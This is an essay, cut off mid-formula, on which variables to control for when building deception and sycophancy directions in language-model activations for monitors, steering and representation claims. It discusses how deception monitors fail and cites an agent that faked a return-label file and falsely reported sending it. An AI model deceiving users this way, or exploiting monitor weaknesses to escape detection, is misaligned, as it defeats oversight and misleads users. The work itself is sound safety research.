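# Which Variables to Control For in a Concept Direction: Monitoring, Steering and Claims About What a Model Represents

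## Concept directions, contrast pairs and nuisance variables

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called its activation. A concept direction is a vector in the space of these activations that researchers take to correspond to a concept, such as refusal, happiness or deception. They usually find it by running the model on examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, then comparing the activations. Researchers use such vectors to watch models for misbehaviour, to change what models do, and to argue about what models represent. But the two sets of examples rarely differ only in the concept. Any other difference can also end up in the vector, so researchers have to decide which differences to remove.

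### Activations and the mean difference

Most of this work reads activations from what engineers call the residual stream, which Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, describe in the standard way. Each token starts as a vector h. Every layer then has two components: an attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

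h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since the layers add vectors to a running sum, it is natural to look for concepts as vectors and to try adding or subtracting one by hand. The idea that concepts take this form is a working hypothesis, which may hold for only some concepts.

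The simplest recipe for finding a direction needs a contrastive dataset, meaning two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, allows the negative set to hold either opposites of the concept or unrelated material, which is already a choice with consequences: "happy minus sad" and "happy minus neutral" need not be the same vector. The researcher fixes a layer and a token position, records the activation h(x) for each example x, and takes the mean difference:

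d = average of h(x) over the positive examples − average of h(x) over the negative examples

A toy model shows what gets into d. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of a baseline, a vector v_c that is present when the concept is, a vector v_z that is present when some other property z is, and noise. Let z be hedging, the use of phrases like "it may be that". Taking averages on both sides and subtracting leaves

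d ≈ v_c + (share of positives with z − share of negatives with z) · v_z

As a first approximation, a variable contributes to the mean difference in proportion to how much its average differs between the positive and negative examples. If 80% of the positive examples hedge and 30% of the negative ones do, the direction contains half of the hedging vector. If the same share hedges on both sides, the direction contains none of it, however many examples hedge. The effects of different properties on real activations may not simply add up, though, and two properties together can have an effect that neither has alone.

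Collecting more examples solves only part of this problem. *Steering by Influence* (2026) observes that a direction computed from gradients on a single prompt and completion also picks up lexical and semantic features of that example. Its remedy is to use many pairs and keep what consistently goes with the concept. Averaging activations over many pairs likewise reduces the influence of features peculiar to single examples, but it does not remove a property that accompanies the concept in every pair. If the positive text is always longer, the vector will include length whether it is computed from ten pairs or a thousand.

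*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that writers often use "difference of means" loosely for different methods. Some methods use a single pair and do no averaging. Others compute the difference within each pair and then take the first principal component, the axis along which those differences vary most. Here, "mean difference" always refers to the formula above.

### Reading, adding and ablating a direction

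A second way to get a direction is to train a linear probe. The usual probe is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum w·h + b from the activation h and converts it into an estimated probability that the example is positive. Training adjusts w and b until these estimates fit the labels. The weight vector w is then a concept direction, and w·h is the score. Activations can also be scored without training, by their inner product with the mean difference. The two directions often differ, because training favours whatever separates the classes best, including low-variance directions in which the class averages differ only a little.

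Researchers usually measure how well a score separates two classes by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, and 0.5 is chance. A score with an AUROC well below 0.5 is still informative. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that reversing the sign of a score changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a, so a score with an AUROC of 0.1 separates the classes fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order. The AUROC does not account for the alarm threshold, which anyone running a probe on live traffic has to choose. It also depends on the labels. The same probe can have one AUROC for "the prompt asked for deception" and another for "the statement is false", so readers need to know which label the author used to interpret the result.

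The same vector can serve to change the model. To steer, one adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. In the common method called contrastive activation addition, v is a mean difference, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the practice of adding it at every token position during generation. To ablate, one subtracts from the activation exactly its component along v:

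h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

Afterwards the activation has an inner product of zero with v, and a probe along v reads the same value for every input.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) separates these operations by the kind of evidence they provide. Reading a concept accurately from a direction shows that the two are correlated. If adding the vector changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence of a causal effect. If ablating it lowers performance, that is evidence that the model needed what the direction carried. A good probe alone therefore does not show whether the model uses what the probe reads.

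### The instruction-pair deception dataset

Some contrastive datasets come close to varying only one thing. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ only in the last word. Even in these pairs, the concept of happiness and the word "happy" change together.

Deception is much harder to isolate, and the dataset that many deception probes start from will serve as the running example. Zou and colleagues built the original version. They took true statements from a collection by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), and placed each one in the model's mouth after a request to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) turned these instruction pairs into a probe for strategic deception. The version followed here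 is the one that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe. It works like this:

1. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Put it after a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world."
3. Put the same statement after a second system prompt, identical except that "an honest" becomes "a deceptive".
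4. Run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at one layer for each token of the statement.
5. Drop the last five tokens of the statement, average over the rest, and train a logistic regression to tell which prompt came first.

The researcher feeds in the statement as though the model had written it as its reply, a practice known as token-forcing. These data contain no examples of anyone deceiving anyone else.

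Natarajan and colleagues drop the last tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether it is literally true. The example above then stops at "The blue whale is the", and the next word could still be "largest" or "smallest". Truth is already the same on both sides of a pair, because both contain the same sentence, but the two sides can still differ in whether the reply follows the instruction. If every statement in the set is true, as in the version by Zou and colleagues, the complete sentence follows the honest prompt and violates the deceptive one, so this difference matches the label perfectly. Cutting the sentence short removes most of the difference. Using equal numbers of true and false statements under both prompts would balance it.

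What else differs between the two sides, or may differ?

- The instruction differs in every pair, since it defines the label. One text contains the word "honest" and the other the word "deceptive", and the activations of all later tokens can carry a trace of that.
- An intention to mislead, or whatever inside the model plays that part, is what the researcher hopes the second prompt will produce. Natarajan and colleagues read the resulting direction as one of deceptive intent. The dataset cannot confirm this by itself, because the supposed intention comes and goes with the instruction, and the forced reply offers no behaviour by which to check it.
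- Falsity is the same on both sides here. It would differ if the model wrote its own replies and did as the prompt asked.
- Role-play is harder to judge. Both prompts begin with "Pretend", so pretending as such is balanced. But an honest speaker is close to how a chat model ordinarily behaves, and a deceptive speaker is a character. Part of the direction may stand for playing someone else, which would fit the complaint that such probes react to fiction.
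- Style cannot differ in the words themselves, which are identical. In datasets of replies that models write themselves it can: *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) names hedging, shorter responses and an altered register as things that may go along with deception. Even with forced text, the model may be preparing to continue in a different register.
- Uncertainty over the next token may differ too. After "The blue whale is the", a model under the honest prompt has one obvious continuation, while one under the deceptive prompt might spread its probability over many falsehoods. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) is careful to keep this apart from the model's belief in its answer, and a model can indeed be unsure of its wording while the fact itself is in no doubt.

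For falsity, Jayabahu gives an exact account. Consider two labels, "the prompt asked for deception" and "the reply is false". Let f₁ be the share of false replies under the honest prompt and f₂ the share under the deceptive one, with equally many examples of each. The labels agree on an honest-prompt example when the reply is true and on a deceptive-prompt example when it is false, so their rate of agreement is

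½ [(1 − f₁) + f₂]

If a perfectly obedient model writes its own replies, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, so the rate is 1. The instruction and falsehood labels then coincide, and no analysis of those data can distinguish a detector of instructions from a detector of falsehoods. If the same forced statements are used on both sides, f₁ = f₂ and the rate is exactly ½ whatever their value, so the instruction label carries no information about whether a statement is false. Whether a direction can contain falsity therefore depends on who wrote the replies, a detail that a reader could easily miss.

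### Nuisance variables, constitutive features and overcontrol

A nuisance variable is one that the direction should not depend on for a stated use. Common examples are topic, writing style and length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a plain difference of means can pick up these variables, and that some imbalance may remain even after researchers try to balance the dataset. Controlling for a nuisance variable means making the direction independent of it. Researchers can balance the variable by giving both sides the same mixture, or hold it fixed, as the instruction pairs do by keeping the statement the same. They can also let it vary, estimate a direction for it, and project that direction out.

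A constitutive feature is a variable that is part of the concept, so removing it removes some of the concept. Intention to mislead is one of the clearest examples for deception, since a misleading remark made without it is a mistake or an accident. Overcontrol is the error of controlling for a constitutive feature as if it were a nuisance variable. The result can look successful because the direction no longer responds to that variable and the data pass every balance check, even though the direction has lost part of the concept one wanted to measure or change.

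Falsity could plausibly fall on either side of this line, but there is a good case for calling it a nuisance. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true. A model that names last year's office-holder because its training data stop there is honest but not truthful. Deception can also occur without falsehood. In one prompt, Natarajan and colleagues ask for an answer about a different but related matter, which creates a misleading impression without a lie. In others, they ask for evasion or for part of the truth. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also separates deception by fabrication from deception by omission. On this view, a direction that responds to falsity will react to honest errors and miss deception by omission.

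For someone concerned with lying in the narrow sense, Natarajan and colleagues also have a prompt for the overt lie, which tells the model to state the opposite of the fact. Without the falsity, no lie remains. Strictly, lying seems to require only that the speaker *believes* the statement is false, which makes actual falsity a side issue. But on facts as well known as the size of the blue whale, a capable model nearly always takes the false statements to be false, so controlling for actual falsity also removes most of the believed falsity. Separating the two would require examples on which the model is mistaken.

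In the toy model, suppose that lying adds two vectors to the activations, p for the purpose to mislead and f for believed falsity. A direction computed from replies that an obedient model writes itself would be near p + f, and one computed from forced, shortened statements would be near p. Both would also have the other variables on the list mixed in. The second direction is cleaner for a researcher who means deception in general, but overcontrolled for one who means lying, because it leaves out f. Examining the activations can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the direction is for.

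A direction for deception can be put to three uses, and one set of controls may not serve them all. A monitor is a probe with an alarm threshold that runs on a deployed model and must flag deception in whatever setting it occurs. A steering vector must make the model more or less deceptive during generation without changing the rest of its behaviour. A representation claim is the claim that the model has an internal state for deception itself, and that the direction picks out this state rather than something that merely accompanies it.

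## Why a nuisance variable is defined only relative to a question

The argument for choosing controls by use needs only three premises:

1. To say that one direction is better than another, one needs some quantity on which it does better.
2. The three uses differ in that quantity, in the inputs on which one measures it, and in what one does with the direction (reading, adding or ablating).
3. A variable is a nuisance for a given use if the quantity gets worse when the direction depends on that variable.

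So a variable can be a nuisance for one use of a concept direction and harmless, or even helpful, for another. This may not happen often. For deception, the nuisance variables might turn out to be nearly the same for monitoring, steering and claims about what a model represents, in which case one vector that controls for them would work for all three. How much they differ depends on the models and the texts they handle.

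The argument depends mostly on the claim that the uses differ. For a monitor, a reasonable measure is the share of deceptive transcripts it catches at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. The inputs are whatever the deployed model handles, and the operator only reads the activations. For steering, the measure is how much the deceptive behaviour changes, minus the damage to everything else, on the prompts the steered model will receive. A representation claim has to account for the results better than rival explanations do, such as that the direction tracks an instruction or a tone. The inputs for testing it can be as artificial as the researcher likes, since they are meant to distinguish between these explanations, and the researcher will probably want to ablate the direction as well as read it.

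Two reasonable measures of a single vector's effect can give conflicting results. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) computed a mean-difference vector for sycophancy, which in their data means agreeing with a user's false claim. They tested it in two settings on an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the first, they added the vector to the tokens of a candid exchange while the model read it, and the model judged whether the assistant in the exchange was being sycophantic. In the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and a second language model graded the reply for sycophancy from 1 to 10. On arithmetic questions, at one strength, the vector moved the model's judgements *away* from those it gave for truly sycophantic exchanges, while the grade for its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. This result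 is weak evidence, because it was an outlier among the strengths they tried, the replies had become much less coherent, and they had not checked the grader against human raters. But their advice to choose the reported metric according to the task seems right, because monitoring relies on the model's perception of a text, while an intervention is meant to change what the model does.

The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Bajwa and Poesio also trained deception probes on instruction pairs much like the running example, with 306 true facts, and tested them on two sets, AI Liar and Roleplaying. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are identical, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes one of them deceptive. In Roleplaying, the prompt and the question are the same and the replies differ. All but one of their five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar, but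 the best AUROC on Roleplaying was 0.706.

The tokens of a reply carry over information from the system prompt. On AI Liar this information is the only evidence there is, so removing it would leave a researcher with nothing. On Roleplaying it cannot separate the classes by itself, because both replies follow the same prompt. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this difference explains the gap, though model size may account for some of it, since the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on a model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.964 on Roleplaying.

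### Good and bad controls in causal inference

Social scientists face the same problem with regression, where controlling for a variable roughly means comparing only cases that share its value. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, warn that the usual textbooks may leave readers thinking that more controls are always better. They use 18 small causal diagrams to show that adding a control can remove bias, create it or do neither.

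A mediator is a variable through which a cause has some of its effect. Suppose an exercise programme lowers blood pressure by 1 point directly. It also takes 2 kilos off the average participant, and each lost kilo lowers blood pressure by another 3 points, so weight is a mediator. The total effect is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 points. A regression that controls for weight compares participants and non-participants of equal weight, so it estimates only the direct effect of 1 point.

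Controlling for weight was a mistake if the question was how much the programme helps. Cinelli and colleagues call this mistake overcontrol bias. But if the question was how much the programme would help with everybody's weight held constant, controlling for weight was necessary and 1 point is the right answer. The people and the causal story are the same in both cases.

Even when the question is clear, we have to know, or assume, something about what causes what to choose which variables to control for. Suppose that diet affects both weight and blood pressure, and nobody has recorded it. The estimate of the total effect of exercise on blood pressure is still fine if we don't control for weight. But controlling for weight now biases the estimate of the direct effect, because people who exercised and still weigh as much as those who didn't will tend to have worse diets. The comparison at equal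 weight is then partly a comparison of diets.

In the deception example, falsity often plays the same role as weight. A speaker who intends to mislead may say something false, and the falsehood misleads the listener. Someone who wants to capture everything the intention brings about in a reply should not control for falsity, but one who wants to isolate the intention from any falsehood should hold it fixed, as the instruction pairs do. The analogy is loose, since a mean difference is a vector of activations rather than an estimated effect on an outcome. But in both cases, whether to control for a variable depends on what one is trying to estimate.

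### Validity as a property of uses

In educational testing, Messick similarly argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people give to a test's scores, and of the actions that meaning is supposed to justify, rather than of the test itself.

Messick names two main threats to a test's validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the trait it should measure, just as overcontrol removes part of the concept from a direction. Construct-irrelevant variance means that other traits affect the scores, in the way nuisance variables affect a direction.

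If a test of subject knowledge is written in difficult prose, poor readers will score too low, so reading skill contaminates the scores as a measure of knowledge. But if the scores are used only to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and knowledge of the subject, Messick says that reading skill is a valid source of differences in the scores. Rewriting the test in plain language would make it a better measure of knowledge but might make it worse at predicting who will do the job well.

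*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the measurement theorist Kane's framework, turns this into a procedure. Researchers write down the chain of inferences from a score to a decision, identify the most questionable assumptions, and collect evidence on them. The crucial assumptions depend on the decision. For a deception monitor, one is likely to be that deployed traffic resembles the training data. For a steering vector, one might be that the vector changes only what its label suggests.

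Within that field, Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016) that support for what scores mean and support for what people do with them are incompatible concerns, and that combining them has held validity theory back. Separating them would suit concept directions rather well, because a representation claim is about meaning, while monitoring and steering are uses. Messick, by contrast, thinks that evidence about meaning underlies every use. This disagreement matters particularly for monitors, because their builders may have very few real cases of deception on which to test usefulness directly.

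### Estimands and the three levels of causal question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the causal vocabulary to language models and ask anyone making a claim about a model's internals to state three things.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question. A probe's estimand is how well one can decode a concept from the activations, and a steering experiment's is how much the output changes when one perturbs them. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations needed to estimate such an effect. The *equivalence class* contains all the hypotheses that one cannot distinguish using the available ways of interacting with the model. For example, if one of two iron filings is magnetised, looking at them and weighing them will not show which, but a magnet will.

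In the instruction pairs, a trace of the word "deceptive" always occurs together with an intention to mislead, so we can't tell from them which of the two the direction follows. This doesn't matter for a monitor if the two also occur together in deployment. But a claim that the model represents an intention to mislead requires evidence that the direction follows the intention rather than the word.

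Joshi and colleagues then sort causal questions into three levels, following Judea Pearl, and use refusal as their example.

- **Association.** Do certain activations go along with refusing? If so, one may say that refusal is decodable from this layer. One may not say that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** Does the rate of refusal change if one replaces the activations at a layer with some other value? If so, one may say that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. One may not say that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals).
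- **Counterfactual.** Take one prompt on which a jailbreak worked. What change to the activations would have made the model refuse? An answer licenses a statement about that one run. Extending it to other inputs takes a model of how the parts of the system depend on each other.

Evidence from one level does not justify claims at a higher one. This affects the choice of controls because a common cause matters differently at different levels. Joshi and colleagues point out that earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations at the layer under study and the refusal. This does not undermine a prediction as long as the link between the activations and the refusal is stable, but a claim that the activations cause the refusal requires ruling out that other concept.

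Joshi and colleagues also suggest, as a direction for research rather than a result, that tasks need different amounts of disentangling. Classifying inputs into two groups requires recovering the underlying variables only up to an affine transformation (an invertible linear mixing plus a shift), because groups that a flat boundary could separate before the mixing remain separable after it. Steering may require separating the concept's dimensions from those of other concepts, though the concept's own dimensions can be mixed with each other. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires recovering each variable separately. Their list of tasks does not include showing that one direction represents deception and nothing else, but this looks at least as demanding as editing.

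They distinguish two claims about steering that are easy to confuse. The first is that the output shifts as the vector's strength increases, and the second is that the vector corresponds to an internal variable the model uses to compute its behaviour. A steering experiment supports only the first, because the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may have the same effect, and the change may occur through a process the model does not ordinarily use.

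### A hedging tone, worked through

Suppose 80% of deceptive texts hedge and 20% of honest ones do. Hedging isn't part of what deception means, but whether to balance it across deceptive and honest texts depends on the question we are asking.

For a monitor, hedging is evidence. Take 10,000 texts, of which 1% are deceptive. Of the 100 deceptive texts, 80 hedge, and so do 1,980 of the 9,900 honest ones. A text that hedges is therefore deceptive with probability 80/2,060, or about 3.9%. In terms of odds,

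1/99 × (0.8/0.2) = 4/99

A probability of 3.9% is too low to justify an alarm, but the factor of 4 also applies on top of other evidence. Suppose another feature multiplies the odds by 20 and is independent of tone both among deceptive texts and among honest ones. That feature alone would raise the probability to 17%, and adding hedging would raise it to 45%. A researcher who balanced the tone away would lose this useful evidence.

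All this depends on the 80% and 20% hedging rates holding in deployment. If half of the honest texts and half of the deceptive texts hedge, the factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and tone provides no evidence. A score based only on hedging would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the training data and 0.50 in deployment. A probe that combined tone with better evidence would still work to some extent, but tone would add noise to its scores. If the deployed model drafts medical advice, honest texts may hedge more than deceptive ones, and the probe's tone component would then push its scores in the wrong direction.

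These deployment frequencies hardly matter for steering. In the toy model, the mean difference d contains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the tone vector, v_tone, so adding αd also adds 0.6α of v_tone, however common hedging is in ordinary texts. If v_tone makes the model hedge, and doesn't just record hedges it has already read, a positive α will make the model hedge more. A negative α, used to make the model more honest, is probably more worrying, because the model would then hedge less even where it is unsure and ought to say so. Balancing the tone before computing the direction removes the problem.

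An exception is when the model misleads by hedging, for example by burying a clear fact under qualifications. For someone who wants to stop that, hedging plays the same role as weight in the exercise example, and removing it from the direction could also remove part of the behaviour they want to change.

Claiming that a model represents deception requires comparing deceptive and honest texts that have the same tone. This means subtracting the activations for honest hedged texts from those for deceptive hedged texts, doing the same for texts without hedges, and averaging the two differences. Tone is constant within each comparison, so its coefficient is zero. If the resulting direction still separates deception from honesty, hedging doesn't explain the separation.

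But this comparison can go wrong in the same way as the one with weight and diet. Cinelli and colleagues give a well-known example: babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, they die less often. A plausible reason is that something else must have caused a non-smoker's baby to have low birth weight, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

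The same can happen with tone. Say that the model is unsure of its facts in 20% of texts, honest or deceptive. It always hedges when it is unsure. When it is sure, it never hedges in honest texts but does so in 75% of deceptive ones. This gives the 20% and 80% from before:

- honest: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
- deceptive: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8

Without a control for tone, being unsure is equally common in honest and deceptive texts, so it contributes nothing to the mean difference. Among the hedged texts, the model is unsure in all of the honest ones but only a quarter of the deceptive ones (0.2/0.8). The difference within hedged texts therefore includes −0.75 times whatever vector represents being unsure. Controlling for tone has introduced this variable into the comparison. Comparing texts that match in both tone and sureness would avoid this, if the researcher can measure sureness.

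### The deception variables by use

The same reasoning applies to the variables that differ, or may differ, between the two sides of the instruction pairs.

| Variable | Monitor | Steering vector | Representation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Remove if the worry is a model that deceives unprompted; keep if it is an operator who orders deception | Remove whatever makes the model talk *about* honesty or deception | Remove: the direction might only be a trace of the word "deceptive" |
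| Intention to mislead | Keep: the alarm is for this | Keep: this is what should change | Keep: the claim is about this |
| Falsity | Keep if the worry is lying; remove if it is evasion or omission, or if honest errors are common | Remove if the model must still write false sentences on request, as for quiz questions | Remove for a claim about deception in general; keep believed falsity for a claim about lying |
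| Role-play | Remove if users often ask for fiction, which would cause false alarms | Remove: the model might otherwise lose the ability to play characters | Remove: "playing someone else" is a rival explanation |
| Style, such as hedging or length | Keep while its link with deception holds in deployment | Remove: it would show in the text | Compare within each style |
| Uncertainty over the next token | Keep only if it goes with deception in deployment, which hard but honest questions may prevent | Remove: the wording could become more erratic or more rigid | Hold fixed: it is a rival explanation |

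The decision about whether to control for intention to mislead is the same for all three uses, as one might expect of a feature that is part of the concept. Claims about what a model represents have the strictest requirements, because one rival explanation that hasn't been ruled out is enough to put the claim in doubt. For monitors, most decisions about what to control for depend on the deployed model's traffic, which its developers may not know in advance.

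Two people who both say they want a monitor could most easily disagree about whether to control for the instruction's wording and for falsity. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that its contrastive probes detect whether the model is under a deceptive prompt, not whether the deception succeeded. Such probes could suit an operator who needs to know that a model is working under deceptive instructions, even when its output happens to be correct. Someone who has to verify the outputs would need another method.

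### Would a sharper definition settle the matter?

One could object that all this variety comes from vagueness. "Deception", for example, covers lying, evasion and telling half the truth. On this view, if researchers said exactly which of these they meant, they would know which variables belong to the concept, and every other variable would be a nuisance whatever the direction was used for.

A sharper definition settles some disputes. Messick gives an example from mathematics tests. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader goal that the American mathematics teachers' standards call mathematical power. Once the test maker has said which of the two the test is for, it is fairly clear whether communication skill is relevant. The disagreement over falsity is largely of this kind.

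The hedging example still holds, though, even if deception is defined precisely and the definition excludes hedging. Hedging that appears in 80% of deceptive cases and 20% of honest ones multiplies the odds of deception by 4, so a monitor that ignores it loses evidence. A falling barometer is not part of a storm either, but a sailor trying to predict one should not control for it. Reading skill in the job example is a similar case, since the meaning of subject knowledge is already clear there.

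If the definition of a concept includes its use, as in "deception as it appears in this company's traffic", then the definition changes with the use. Which variables count as nuisances therefore still depends on the question, contrary to the objection.

A good definition of a concept determines its constitutive features, and for representation claims this nearly determines the nuisance variables too. For a monitor or a steering vector it doesn't. Even "monitoring for deception" may be too broad a description of a use. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in their probes' performance. A universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes with hindsight, which inflates the larger figure, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that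 knowing the type of deception beforehand would bring a similar improvement. They advise organisations to decide which threats they face and match their probes to them.

### Does use-dependence make any choice acceptable?

The opposite worry is that if nuisance variables depend on the question, a researcher can defend any set of controls by picking a suitable question.

Once the use is fixed, however, a choice of controls can be plainly wrong. Keeping tone in a monitor is a mistake if deployed texts hedge equally on both sides, even if no one notices. A builder who keeps tone is assuming that its association with the concept will hold in deployment, and can check this on a sample of deployed texts with known labels.

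Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument against what they call wholly pragmatic interpretability, the view that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen proxy tasks. They argue that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure at the real goal. They have some sympathy with pragmatism, but warn that without discipline it can become an excuse for vagueness. The AUROC of 0.80 for a score that registers only hedging is a small example of proxy success that doesn't rule out any such explanation.

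Still, the worry is partly justified, because a researcher can choose the question *after* seeing the results. If a probe fails to detect lies, the researcher can relabel it an "intent monitor". If a steering vector has odd side effects, the researcher can present it as evidence of what the model represents. These new descriptions may be correct, but they are new claims and need their own tests.

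There is also some evidence that the wording of claims in this field allows such slippage. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than their methods established. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some writers may use without meaning to overclaim, so it is stronger evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings. A modest remedy is to write down the use, the expected inputs and the quantity before building the direction.

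For some monitors, developers have no labelled deployment data to show which correlates of deception can be trusted, because the behaviour they most want to catch may be rare or may not have happened yet. Messick discusses a parallel situation in testing, where people who cannot collect good evidence that scores predict the outcome have to rely more on evidence about what the scores mean. Such a developer has reason to borrow some of the stricter controls that a representation claim needs. Doing so reduces accuracy somewhat if the correlates would have held up, but a direction that follows deception itself is safer to rely on in unfamiliar conditions than one that follows a tone.

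## Controls for a monitor that must flag misbehaviour in deployment

People can only read so many alarms a day. An operator therefore wants a monitor with a high detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, on the traffic that the deployed model actually handles. The operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, say 1%, and sets the threshold t so that

Pr(score ≥ t, given an honest transcript) = α

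The monitor's quality is then

Pr(score ≥ t, given a deceptive transcript)

AUROC is a poor substitute for the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate because it doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of probe on Kimi K3, a large model with published weights, while it worked as an agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and flagged 30.5% of the bad steps at a 1% false-alarm rate. Another had an AUROC only slightly higher, at 0.98, but flagged 64.5% at the same false-alarm rate, more than twice as many.

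A variable is a nuisance for a monitor if, in deployment, relying on it makes the monitor catch less misbehaviour at the chosen false-alarm rate or raises false alarms above that rate.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and that 1 run in 10,000 involves sabotage. That makes 10 bad runs. A monitor that catches 70% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones produces 7 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The odds that an alarm is real are

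1/9,999 × 0.70/0.01 ≈ 1/143

so about 0.7% of alarms are real. This monitor can still be worth having. If the company read 1,007 runs chosen at random, it would find 0.1 bad runs a day on average, so the monitor improves the yield by a factor of 70. But the company needs people, or a stronger model, to read a thousand runs a day. If it can only afford a hundred, it has to raise the threshold until about 0.1% of honest runs set off an alarm, and the detection rate at 1% is no longer the number it needs.

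A reader also can't compare two monitors without knowing whether each one's rates are per run or per turn. Suppose a run has 20 turns and the monitor scores each one, with a 1% false alarm rate per turn. If false alarms are independent, 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of honest runs will have at least one, which is about 18,000 runs a day. False alarms probably cluster in particular runs, so the true number would be lower. Detection per run rises as well, since a bad run may give the monitor several chances.

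### What a correlate is worth while it lasts

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must return a cabinet bought online and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

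The tool failed in both runs, so tool failure is not itself deception. It could still correlate with deception, since an agent has more to cover up when its work has gone wrong. Should a monitor use tool failure as evidence of deception?

As a toy example, suppose the monitor combines two scores. The core score is computed from the activations while the agent writes its report, and the trouble score counts earlier problems with tools. Among honest runs, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among deceptive runs, the core score has mean 2 and the trouble score has mean 1.5, with the same standard deviation. Within each class, the scores are normally distributed and independent. The best combination weights them in the ratio 2 to 1.5, which puts the two classes √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 for the core score alone. The operator sets the threshold for 1%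 false alarms on the old traffic. The monitor is then deployed in one of four situations.

| In deployment | Detection with trouble score | False alarms with trouble score | Detection without it | False alarms without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 57% | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Deceptive runs no longer have more trouble than honest ones | 23% | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Deceptive runs have 1.5 less trouble than honest ones | 5% | 1% | 37% | 1% |
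| An outage gives honest runs as much trouble as deceptive ones | 57% | 8% | 37% | 1% |

If nothing changes, balancing away the trouble score is overcontrol. Detection falls from 57% to 37%, so the invented company misses two more of its ten bad runs each day. It gains nothing, because the false-alarm rate was already 1%.

The second and third rows show what happens if the link breaks. If the only risk is that the link vanishes, an operator who wants to maximise expected detection should keep the trouble score when the link has more than about a 41% chance of holding. If the only risk is that the link reverses, the threshold is about 62%. An operator more concerned with the worst case would want a higher chance than these.

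During the outage, detection stays at 57%, but the operator's readers get eight times as many false alarms. Only the honest traffic has changed, so this kind of failure is easy to overlook if one thinks only about what deception looks like.

A correlate is worth keeping as long as deceptive and honest runs differ on it in deployment roughly as they did in training. It becomes a nuisance variable when that difference shrinks or reverses, or could be removed by further training of the model.

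### Using an unstable feature safely

Besides keeping a correlate at its old weight or dropping it, there is a third option, which *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) develops for classifiers in general. The paper calls a feature *stable* if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment, and *unstable* if that probability changes. It shows that a classifier can relearn how an unstable feature relates to the label in a new environment, without new labels, instead of discarding the feature as is usually advised.

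Applied to a deception monitor, with hedging as the unstable feature, the method would go like this:

1. Train a predictor on the stable feature alone, and calibrate it so that its probabilities are right on average.
2. Run it on unlabelled traffic from the new environment and record its guesses.
3. Measure how often it guesses "deceptive" on texts that hedge and on texts that don't.
4. Correct these shares for the predictor's own error rates.
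5. Combine the corrected evidence from hedging with the stable prediction.

For the correction, let ε₀ be the share of honest texts that the predictor guesses to be honest, and ε₁ the share of deceptive texts that it guesses to be deceptive. Then

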